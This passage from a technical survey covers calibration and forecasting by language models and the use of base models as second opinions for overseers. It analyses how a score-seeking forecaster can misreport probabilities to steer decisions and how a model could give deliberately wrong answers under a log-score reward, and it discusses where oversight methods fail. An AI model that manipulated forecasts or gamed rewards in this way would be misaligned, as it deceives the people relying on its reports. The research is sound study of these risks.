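A base model's conditional likelihoods may not answer that question, because regulators mostly guarantee deposits at banks in trouble. Suppose 10% of banks are weak, and that with a guarantee the chance of a run is 30% at a weak bank and 2% at a sound one. If 80% of the guarantees in past text went to weak banks, runs followed about 24% of those guarantees. But if a regulator guaranteed deposits at a bank picked at random, the chance of a run would be about 5%. A prompt that makes clear whether the bank is weak would remove the discrepancy.

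Conditional forecasts also give a score-seeking forecaster a new way to cheat. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, a decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected log score is 0.693 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B, so the false claim about A is never tested. The expected score improves to 0.562 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

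Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each relative to the others. If a lie leads to a more predictable outcome, all of them benefit equally, so the gain cancels out. The decision-maker also uses the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster falsely reports 20% for A and another honestly reports 50%, the decision-maker still chooses A, and the liar's expected score is 0.223 worse than the honest forecaster's.

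Hudson proves that under this scheme every equilibrium leads to the best action and honest forecasts about it. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters have access to the true probabilities, which real models don't. In a toy environment, training on the relative score made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that models had learned earlier.

Heitzig would have the model report a set of probabilities, so that it doesn't have to choose between self-fulfilling answers. In the main example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, so picking one would mean picking the startup's prospects. Requiring only that the true probability fall somewhere in the set doesn't settle the matter, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both qualify. So does the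 whole range from 0 to 1. Heitzig instead requires a set $C$ with

$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\},$$

where $f(C')$ is the chance of success after people act on the answer $C'$. The set then contains exactly the probabilities that could result from acting on any part of it, including the empty part, which stands for no answer. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists. The model reports that one and has nothing left to choose.

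If answers must be intervals and the reaction is well behaved, the result is easy to compute, running from the probability without a forecast to the value that repeated publishing and correcting would reach. For the first bank curve, that is 10% to 50%. In the startup example, where the chance without an answer is 0.4, the smallest set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value gives the range from 0.1 to 0.9, which represents the optimistic outcomes more fairly but gives the founder very little information. Both versions require the model to know how people would react to answers it never gives, but outcomes show only how they reacted to the answer it gave. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the other reactions.

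### A model that treats its guesses as evidence

Feedback can also distort a forecast before anyone reads it. When a base model writes several sentences and then a probability, it treats its own sentences as part of the document, as if someone who knew the facts had written them.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. The model then has to choose a box without that knowledge. It picks each box half the time, as it should. But in the records the opened box always contained the prize, so once the model has picked box 1, it predicts the prize with probability 1, when the right probability is still one half.

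The remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which says nothing about the facts that came before it. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize, $a$ the chosen box and $o$ what the box contains, the right prediction is

$$P(o \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The ordinary conditional probability would replace $P(\theta)$ with $P(\theta \mid a)$, which causes the false certainty. The model may still learn from what it finds in the box. The remedy requires knowing which variables cause which, and this often can't be determined from text alone. The problem disappears if the model can see everything the expert saw, because its choice then adds no information.

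The same thing can happen in a written forecast. Suppose a base model assigns a 60% probability to the incumbent leading in the latest polls, and gives the incumbent an 80% chance of winning if ahead and 30% if behind. Its forecast should be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. If it first writes an analysis stating that the incumbent leads, which is a guess, it will then forecast 80%. In another sample, it might write that the incumbent trails and forecast 30%.

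Averaging many samples drawn at temperature 1 would bring the forecast back to 60%. At a temperature near zero, the incumbent would lead in nearly every sample, and the average would stay close to 80%. Retrieving a poll with a search engine also avoids the problem, because the poll is real evidence.

### Picking the highest of many scores

A forecaster may use a model to compare many options, such as ten plans for a product launch, and act on the one with the highest estimated probability of success. That estimate will tend to be too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the *optimizer's curse*.

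Suppose each of the ten plans has a 50% chance of success, and the model scores each one at random as either 0.3 or 0.7. The scores are right on average, but at least one plan scores 0.7 in 99.9% of cases, so the highest-scoring plan almost always looks 20 percentage points better than it is. With only two plans, the highest score averages 0.6, and with three it averages 0.65. The average error grows toward 20 points as the forecaster compares more plans.

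These scores are calibrated only on average, because plans that score 0.7 succeed half the time. If plans that score 0.7 succeeded 70% of the time, and each plan's score and outcome were independent of the others', choosing the highest score would cause no bias. Choosing among related plans can cause bias even when each score is calibrated. Suppose two plans are drafts of the same idea and have the same true chance of success, which is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The model judges each draft separately and identifies the true chance correctly 75% of the time, so its calibrated scores are 0.4 and 0.6. When the drafts get different scores, the two judgments cancel out and the true chance averages 0.5, but the chosen draft's score is 0.6. Over all cases, the chosen draft's score averages about 0.54, while the true chance averages 0.50.

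Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this bias can make large benefits appear where there are none, even when the model is accurate and well calibrated. They examined 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions, and all but two relied on an evaluation method open to the bias.

Scoring the winner again helps if the second score has independent errors. In the example of ten plans, the second score would average 0.5. Asking the same model again may only repeat the mistake. Bastani and colleagues found that using separate data for choosing and evaluating doesn't reliably solve the problem when a model still does the evaluating. The safest check is to try the chosen option and record what happens. A single launch gives only one success or failure, but the results of many such choices show how much too high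 the winning scores are.

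## Methods that restore calibration, with and without the base model

A user can keep a chat model's answer and take the confidence from another source, such as the base model or a record of how often similar answers were right. Developers can also retrain the chat model to improve its own confidence estimates. Both approaches try to match confidence to accuracy, whereas presenting an answer to the model as if it came from the user only lowers the model's confidence.

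### Scoring the answer with the base model

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, use the base model to score what the chat model wrote. The chat model first answers the question. The base model then reads the same prompt and answer, and its output layer gives a probability for each token of the answer. The average is the confidence:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

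where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the answer's tokens. If the chat model answers "Thomas Jefferson", and the base model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.50 and then "Jefferson" 0.98, the confidence is 0.74. The base model doesn't have to write anything, but the user does have to run a second model of the same size.

Another version takes less compute because, after setup, it needs only the base model's output layer. Before a model gives probabilities for the next token, it computes a list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which the output layer converts into logits. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the chat model's answers to up to 10,000 questions per dataset and fitted a linear map from the chat model's final hidden states to the base model's. After that, only the chat model has to run. The map converts its hidden states, and the base model's output layer turns the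 result into probabilities. Neither version requires anyone to mark answers as right or wrong.

For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the ECEs were:

| Question set | Chat model's own probabilities | Linear map | Scoring by the base model | Temperature fitted on labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
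| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

BaseCal greatly improved on the chat model's own probabilities, but it brought them close to the right level only on TriviaQA and MMLU. Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B showed much the same pattern on the four free-form datasets. Across the three models, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than both versions of BaseCal in 11 of 12 free-form comparisons. In five of the 12, the base model's probabilities had a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than assigning 50% to every answer.

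Temperature scaling had the advantage of labelled answers from the same question set. When Tan and colleagues fitted Llama's temperature on one free-form set and used it on another, ECE with temperature scaling was 0.089 higher on average, while ECE with the linear map hardly changed. But the map's ECE was much higher to begin with, and adding these changes to the averages in the table still leaves it higher, at about 0.20 compared with about 0.15 for the transferred temperature. In the worst case across the three models, the transferred temperature's ECE rose by 0.216. A base model therefore helps most where a user has no labelled outcomes, or only outcomes from a very different task.

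### Why an average token probability might match accuracy

Tan and colleagues leave open why their method works. The theory of calibration described earlier concerns how often a model gives its own most common answer. It doesn't imply that the average probability of the tokens in another model's answer should equal the chance that the answer is right.

For a one-token answer, such as the letter of an option, the average is the answer's likelihood. This likelihood can match accuracy if the prompt reads like a quiz with a reliable answer key.

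Longer answers introduce two opposite errors in the average token probability. The average can be too low because the base model divides its probability among wordings. It might begin with "Thomas" half the time and with "Jefferson" 45% of the time. Its total probability for Jefferson is then about 94%, but the average for "Thomas Jefferson" is 0.74. The average can also be too high, since the later tokens of a name are often nearly certain once the first one is there. If the chat model gives a wrong and obscure name, the base model's probabilities for its three tokens might be 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95. The probability of the whole name is below 9%, but the average is 0.65.

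This second error should do the most harm where the chat model is often wrong, which would explain the poor results on SQuAD. People wrote SQuAD's questions about particular passages, which the prompt didn't include. Tan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They also didn't test long answers or complex reasoning. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) report in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they studied. One likely cause is that the written reasoning usually determines the answer before the model states it, so any model given that reasoning will assign the answer a high probability, whether or not it is correct.

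### Fitting a temperature where the two models agree

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model only to choose a temperature for the chat model. Its method, DACA, takes unlabelled multiple-choice questions and keeps those on which both models favour the same option. It then finds the temperature that minimises the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities on those questions.

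Questions on which the models disagree would distort the fitted temperature. Suppose the base model gives option A 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each, while the chat model has a logit of 5 for B and 0 for the others, which puts 98% on B. The base model's 60% is its confidence in A, so it doesn't show how often the chat model is right when it picks B. The temperature that best matches the two distributions is infinite, because the base model gives B only 20% and no temperature can bring the chat model's probability for B below 25%, the value at which all four options are equal. Enough questions like this one would make the chat model underconfident on all the others.

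Even if a chat model's confidence matched the base model's perfectly, it would still be miscalibrated if the two models differed in accuracy. If the base model is calibrated and right 68% of the time, its average confidence is 68%. A chat model that copies that confidence but is right 73% of the time will be underconfident by five points on average.

Luo, Wang and colleagues state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. This holds for two options but not in general. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, give the exact condition. If $z$ stands for the chat model's logits and $p$ for the base model's probabilities, a finite temperature is best when

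$$\sum_i p_i z_i > \frac{1}{k}\sum_i z_i.$$

Suppose a chat model gives four answers logits of 5, 4, 0 and 0, and its base model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05. The average logit is 3.8 when weighted by the base probabilities and 2.25 when unweighted. Because the weighted average is higher than the unweighted one but below the top logit, a finite temperature, about 2.9, best fits the chat model to the base probabilities. This is true even though the models prefer different answers and the base model gives the chat model's choice a probability of only 20%.

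Some disagreements are therefore worth keeping. The median rate of disagreement between chat and base models was 28.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 46.7% on the maths problems in MathQA. Luo, Lin and colleagues found that putting roughly half of these questions back into the fit lowered ECE, but putting nearly all of them back lost much of the benefit. Their method weights each disputed question by how strongly the base model and one or more other base models support the chat model's choice. Over 12 chat models, it reduced the average ECE on MedMCQA from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051. Gemma 3 4B alone accounts for a third of that gain.

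DACA doesn't require the chat model's own base model. Three small open base models, used one at a time, reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. This suggests that the base model mainly supplies an estimate of how hard the questions are, which is enough to fit one number. On MMLU, DACA had a lower ECE than a temperature fitted on a small labelled set for three of four chat models. For open-ended questions, DACA works only if both models judge the chat model's answer by P(True).

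Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on MMLU, and direct scoring by the base model did better for all three chat models. Its ECE averaged 0.041, against 0.058 for DACA, and its Brier score averaged 0.155, against 0.177. The difference in Brier scores is probably too large to come from calibration alone, so the base model's scores may also have been better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Both papers report that answers above a given confidence threshold were more often right after the correction. That is weaker evidence of better ranking, because lowering all the confidences would also leave fewer doubtful answers above the threshold.

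Both methods worked after every stage of post-training that the researchers tried. Tan and colleagues used checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B, and Luo, Wang and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the research institute Ai2 had post-trained. The ECEs were:

| Last stage of training | Olmo 2, TriviaQA | With BaseCal's linear map | Llama 3.1, MedMCQA | With DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.058 | 0.149 | 0.046 |
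| DPO | 0.196 | 0.027 | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.252 | 0.060 |

In Tan and colleagues' plots, all three post-trained Olmo 2 checkpoints lie further from the diagonal than the base model. Supervised fine-tuning alone left a large calibration error in both series. Nakkiran and colleagues did not find this in the Mistral series they tested, but they measured semantic confidence. The final stage of reinforcement learning added little further error.

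### Correcting confidence without a base model or labels

Zollo and colleagues offer an alternative for users with neither a base model nor labelled answers. The chat model answers each of a few hundred questions twice. If the two answers agree 70% of the time on questions where the model's token probabilities average about 0.95, the method replaces 0.95 with 0.70. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

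With enough questions, the corrected number approaches the chance that a second answer would agree with the first. That equals the chance of being right only if the model is as consistent as it is accurate. Reward training can make a model more consistent than it is accurate.

### Fine-tuning the chat model on labelled questions

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace overconfidence to *preference collapse*. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, collapse means that

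$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. If 70% of people prefer one response, a collapsed model might give it 95% of the probability that the two responses share. Xiao and colleagues argue that the model carries this habit over to exam questions, where it puts nearly everything on one letter whether or not that letter is right. They infer this from the pattern of errors and don't isolate the cause. But He and colleagues did find that models trained to choose letters in one artificial task became overconfident on MMLU, so such a carry-over is plausible.

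Their remedy, *calibration-aware fine-tuning*, trains the finished chat model on 3,000 labelled multiple-choice questions. In its simplest form, the loss is just the log loss on the correct letter. This brings back the kind of training that rewards calibration, on questions the model sometimes gets wrong. A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. Averaged over four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the results were:

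| Method | ECE, same question sets | ECE, new set | Accuracy, same question sets | Accuracy, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.118 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.076 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.045 | 0.042 | 60.0% | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 0.083 | 0.075 | 77.9% | 72.2% |

The new set was ARC-Challenge, which is also multiple-choice, so it tests transfer to new material but not to a new format. Fine-tuning on answers clearly beat temperature scaling there for two of the four models, roughly tied for the third and did slightly worse for the fourth. The fine-tuning didn't noticeably harm the models' general responses, which a GPT-4 judge preferred to the originals 46% to 62% of the time.

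Training on the questions as well raised accuracy by 20 points on the sets used for training, but by only four points on ARC-Challenge. Xiao and colleagues explain this training's higher calibration error in terms of a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach while remaining perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that nobody knows the threshold for a given model, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

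Another method mixes the weights of the base and chat models instead of training further. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests mixtures ranging from the pure base model to the pure chat model. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), such a mixture often recovers much of the lost calibration and is more accurate than either original model. Creating a mixture requires no training data, but finding the best proportions requires some questions with known answers.

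### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward includes a proper score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, give an answer and state a confidence $q$. The reward is

$$R = C - (q - C)^2,$$

where $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best report is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of

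$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The log score doesn't have this second property. If it replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. A model could instead give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive a reward of zero. When the honest answer's chance of being right is below about 65%, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward.

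Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of maths, science and general questions:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
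|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

All the figures except the classifier's are for stated probabilities, which explains why the untrained base model did so badly. After ordinary reward training, the model must have stated close to 100% almost every time, since its accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 100% and its AUROC was no better than guessing. Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy by about one point and made the stated confidence informative. Unlike most of the other repairs, it also clearly improved discrimination.

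Most of the gain came from the reward, not from having the model discuss its uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without this discussion. But the ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

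Damani and colleagues also measured confidence by averaging the probabilities the ordinary model gave to the answer's tokens. On HotpotQA, this measure had the highest AUROC, 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. So even when likelihoods after reasoning are far too high, they can still help identify which answers to doubt.

### Does the chat model keep the base model's signal?

If the chat model still contains the information behind the base model's confidence, a repair only has to recover it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three model families. They prompted each base model to express different levels of confidence on the same question, then subtracted its average internal activations when it stated less than 25% confidence from those when it stated more than 75%. Averaging these differences over many questions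 gives a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's activations while it generates text.

Steering vectors from the base models also changed the stated confidence of the chat models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chat model's average stated confidence was 11.4% with the strongest negative steering, 87.8% without steering and 95.8% with the strongest positive steering. Miao and Ungar conclude that the confidence direction partly survives post-training, and that overconfidence may occur because the model fails to express a signal it still has.

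The steering vector controls how much confidence the model states, not whether that confidence is justified. Miao and Ungar also trained a probe on a Qwen base model's activations to predict how often the model would answer each question correctly. The predictions correlated well with actual accuracy (0.80), but the probe's direction was almost unrelated to the direction for stated confidence. The steering experiment therefore shows that chat models keep the base model's mechanism for stating confidence, but it doesn't show that they keep its information about how likely its answers are to be correct.

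BaseCal shows that a linear map can recover much of the base model's calibration from the chat model's hidden states, so post-training can't have erased the information. The probes that Sarfati and colleagues trained on chat models also suggest that it survives.

Miao and Ungar's full method uses the probe to estimate the chance of a right answer, then steers the model until it states roughly that number. On the MATH dataset, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method requires known answers to train the probe, and the test averaged 50 stated confidences per question. Anyone who can read the activations could use the probe's estimate directly, so steering is useful mainly when the model itself has to tell a user how sure it is.

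### Labels, access and cost

| Method | Labels | Access | Cost | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes | Chat model's probabilities | Very low | ECE rose by 0.089 on average between free-form sets |
| BaseCal, direct scoring | No | Full base model | One extra pass per answer | Nothing to refit, but ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 across sets |
| BaseCal, linear map | No | Chat model's hidden states; full base model for fitting | One fit, then very low | ECE hardly changed, but was often high |
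| DACA | No | Probabilities from the chat model and any good base model | One fit, then very low | Can refit on unlabelled questions |
| Agreement between two answers | No | Chat model's answers and a score for each | Two answers per fitting question | Depends on consistency matching accuracy |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 3,000 questions | Chat model's weights | Short training run | ECE of 0.042 on a new multiple-choice set |
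| Reward with Brier score | 15,000 to 20,000 questions | Model's weights | Reinforcement learning, 32 answers per question | ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on new sets |
| Probe and steering | Yes | Chat model's activations | 50 extra generations per question in the test | Steering transferred; calibration tested only on MATH |

The ECEs come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The choice often depends on access to the model. A user of a closed model can't fine-tune or steer it, but can fit a temperature, with labels or with DACA, if the interface returns token probabilities. A developer with thousands of labelled questions can train the model with a proper scoring rule, which gives every user better-calibrated stated confidence without running a second model.

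The tests also all use questions with known answers, and most use short factual ones, so they leave out the uncertain outcomes that matter most to a forecaster. When outcomes are uncertain, as in the census experiments, DACA could fit the chat model to a poorly calibrated base model, and nobody would notice the error without labels.

Users will often have to measure the original miscalibration themselves as well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

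## Base models as a second opinion for overseers

An overseer is whoever has to decide whether to trust a model's answer or report, such as a programmer deciding whether to approve a coding assistant's bug fix. The programmer could ask the assistant whether its report is true, but reward training may have taught it to write whatever raters like. Chat models also tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. The assistant's base model had no reward training, and it didn't write the report it would be evaluating.

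A base model's second opinion helps only if its errors differ from the chat model's. Suppose 10% of a chat model's reports are false, and the base model flags 60% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones. Then 40% of the flagged reports are false, compared with only 4.7% of the unflagged ones. If the base model instead shares most of the chat model's errors, it might flag only 20% of the false reports and still flag 10% of the true ones. Then 9% of the unflagged reports are false, which is barely better than the 10% rate without a second opinion.

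The chat model starts from the base model's weights, so the two are likely to share errors. A misconception or missing fact in the training text affects both models. A base model is more likely to catch errors that post-training introduced, such as the overconfidence that BaseCal corrects on short factual questions.

Evidence from real oversight is thin. The relevant experiments mostly test base models on benchmarks, where someone already knows the answers.

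### Predicting another model's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested whether a base model can predict how a judge will rate its answers. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, saw a few examples and then answered open-ended requests. It gave each answer scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4, a chat model, scored the same answers, and the researchers measured agreement as

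$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{average gap}}{9}\right)^2.$$

Before any further training, the base model's agreement was 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three other benchmarks. An agreement of 0.63 implies an average gap of at least 1.8 points, and an agreement of 0.50 implies a gap of at least 2.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as well above chance, but chance is a weak standard here. When the judge gives a 5, a random digit is off by only 2.5 points on average. A model that always wrote 5 would do better than random digits if most of the judge's scores were near the middle. The base model agreed with the judge more on mid-range scores than at the extremes. Its token probabilities contained some information, since the judge's score was among its five most likely digits 77% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for five random digits.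 But favouring the middle of the scale would also raise the 77% figure.

A short training run on 160 examples, which alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the judge's scores, raised agreement on HelpSteer2 to 0.73. The trained model's scores also agreed more closely with those of two judges that were not used in its training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Because so few examples were enough, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had most of the ability.

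However, all three judges are post-trained models, and the experiment measured agreement with their ratings, not accuracy. If GPT-5.4 overrates a confident wrong answer, a base model that predicts the high rating scores perfectly but doesn't alert the overseer to the error. Predicting a judge's scores may save the cost of running the judge, but it doesn't provide an independent opinion.

### Judgments without labels

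Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used base models to judge claims without telling them which claims were true. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels that the base model finds easy to predict from one another. For each claim $x_i$, the model reads the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to the label $y_i$. The score for the whole set $D$ is

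$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled claims}) - I(D),$$

where $I(D)$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

One of the paper's examples has four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that correct code is more harmless than code that cheats on its tests, and the reverse of each. Suppose the model gives every label a probability of 0.90 when the labels are sensible and 0.95 when all four are "true". With $\alpha = 50$, the sensible labels score about −21. The all-true labels score higher, about −14, even after losing four points for two contradictions, each counted twice. The penalty alone may therefore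 be too weak, so ICM also repairs contradictions directly whenever it changes a label.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the labels ICM had produced. This table compares their accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on labels from people or benchmarks, and on labels from GPT-4o:

| Task | ICM labels | Human or benchmark labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K, 8B) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
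| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, 70B) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca, 70B) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a larger scale. They used the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 comparisons of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. Another Anthropic reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with the company's own human labels, rating it higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an Anthropic blog post on the same method, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant built from the Haiku 3.5 base model outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

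*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to use a base model as a second opinion. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, so the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description under the model. It argues that a pretrained model is the best available prior for measuring that length because it comes closest to the distribution that produced the data. But coherent answers can be false, since answers that follow from a widely held but mistaken theory are also easy to predict from one another.

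Later work makes the benchmark results less impressive. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Much of the gain therefore came from showing the model what the task was. Feeding the model's own predictions back in as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

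The TruthfulQA result may also be too high. ICM's consistency rule for that benchmark required answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. For one question about European cities, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all share a label, so a model that could rule out London would automatically get the other three right. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and an overseer without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the run.

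The advantage of training without labels also shrank as more labels became available. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the simpler unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size.

### When truth is not the easiest pattern to find

ICM can find only patterns that are already prominent in the base model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The base model had no information about this preference, so its labels were no better than guesses. The danger to an overseer is greater when the model finds a clear pattern other than truth.

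Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for such cases using Llama 3.1 base models. They tested several ways of prompting the models and of training probes on their activations, but not ICM. In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. A base model's answers can therefore follow a stated opinion without any training to please people, perhaps because people in ordinary text often agree with each other.

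Another test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked which statements were true, nearly all the methods still sorted them mainly by political leaning. A further test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no right answer, and the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths.

In the test closest to real oversight, the methods had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. In practice, an overseer would mostly have examples of safe commands, so at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Under this condition, the only method to separate malicious from safe commands with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. A few labels from an easy task were thus more useful than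 any of the methods without labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in real use could go unnoticed, because people turn to these methods when they have no answers to check against.

Overseers can also bias the second opinion by showing the base model the report they want checked. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how statements in the prompt affect answers to factual questions. Accuracy fell for every model, and false statements lowered it the most. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 79.4% to 22.4%. A false report could sway a base model in the same way, and the model's agreement would then come partly from having read the report.

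### Work that needs long reasoning

Checking a proof or a large code change takes many steps, and a model has little room to work through them when it only gives a probability for the word "True". Even after fine-tuning on correct labels, the 8B model in the table misjudged 22% of solutions to grade-school maths problems. A larger model would do better, but the unsupervised Claude assistant scored lower on maths and code, which suggests that size doesn't remove the problem. Wen and colleagues instead suspect that it scored lower because Anthropic's human labels are especially good for those tasks.

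If an overseer lets the base model reason in writing before giving a verdict, the model treats its own guesses as evidence. The theory that explains the model's calibration also doesn't cover answers reached through long reasoning. The case for consulting it is therefore weakest for complex technical work, which people also find hardest to check themselves.

Many reports also concern events that the base model has no record of. If an assistant writes that all the tests passed, the base model can estimate how often such statements are true, but the test log is much better evidence of whether these particular tests passed.

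### Labelling text by its source

A base model can imitate an unreliable author partly because its training text rarely identifies its author. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial differences in style. One proposal is to label training text with its author, date, type of publication and reliability where known. Training would still consist of prediction, so the model would remain a statistical model of its data. A user could then ask for the probability of an answer in a reliable reference work from 2026, instead of hoping the prompt implies such a source.

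Developers could also train such a model to be consistent. For example, training could penalize it for writing a news article for 2026 and then dating the same article to 2019, or for giving different probabilities to two wordings of the same question.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a system that separates claims from facts. The system would record most text in the form "this source claimed X", which is true even if X is false. It would treat the truth of X as a separate unknown and estimate its probability from all the evidence.

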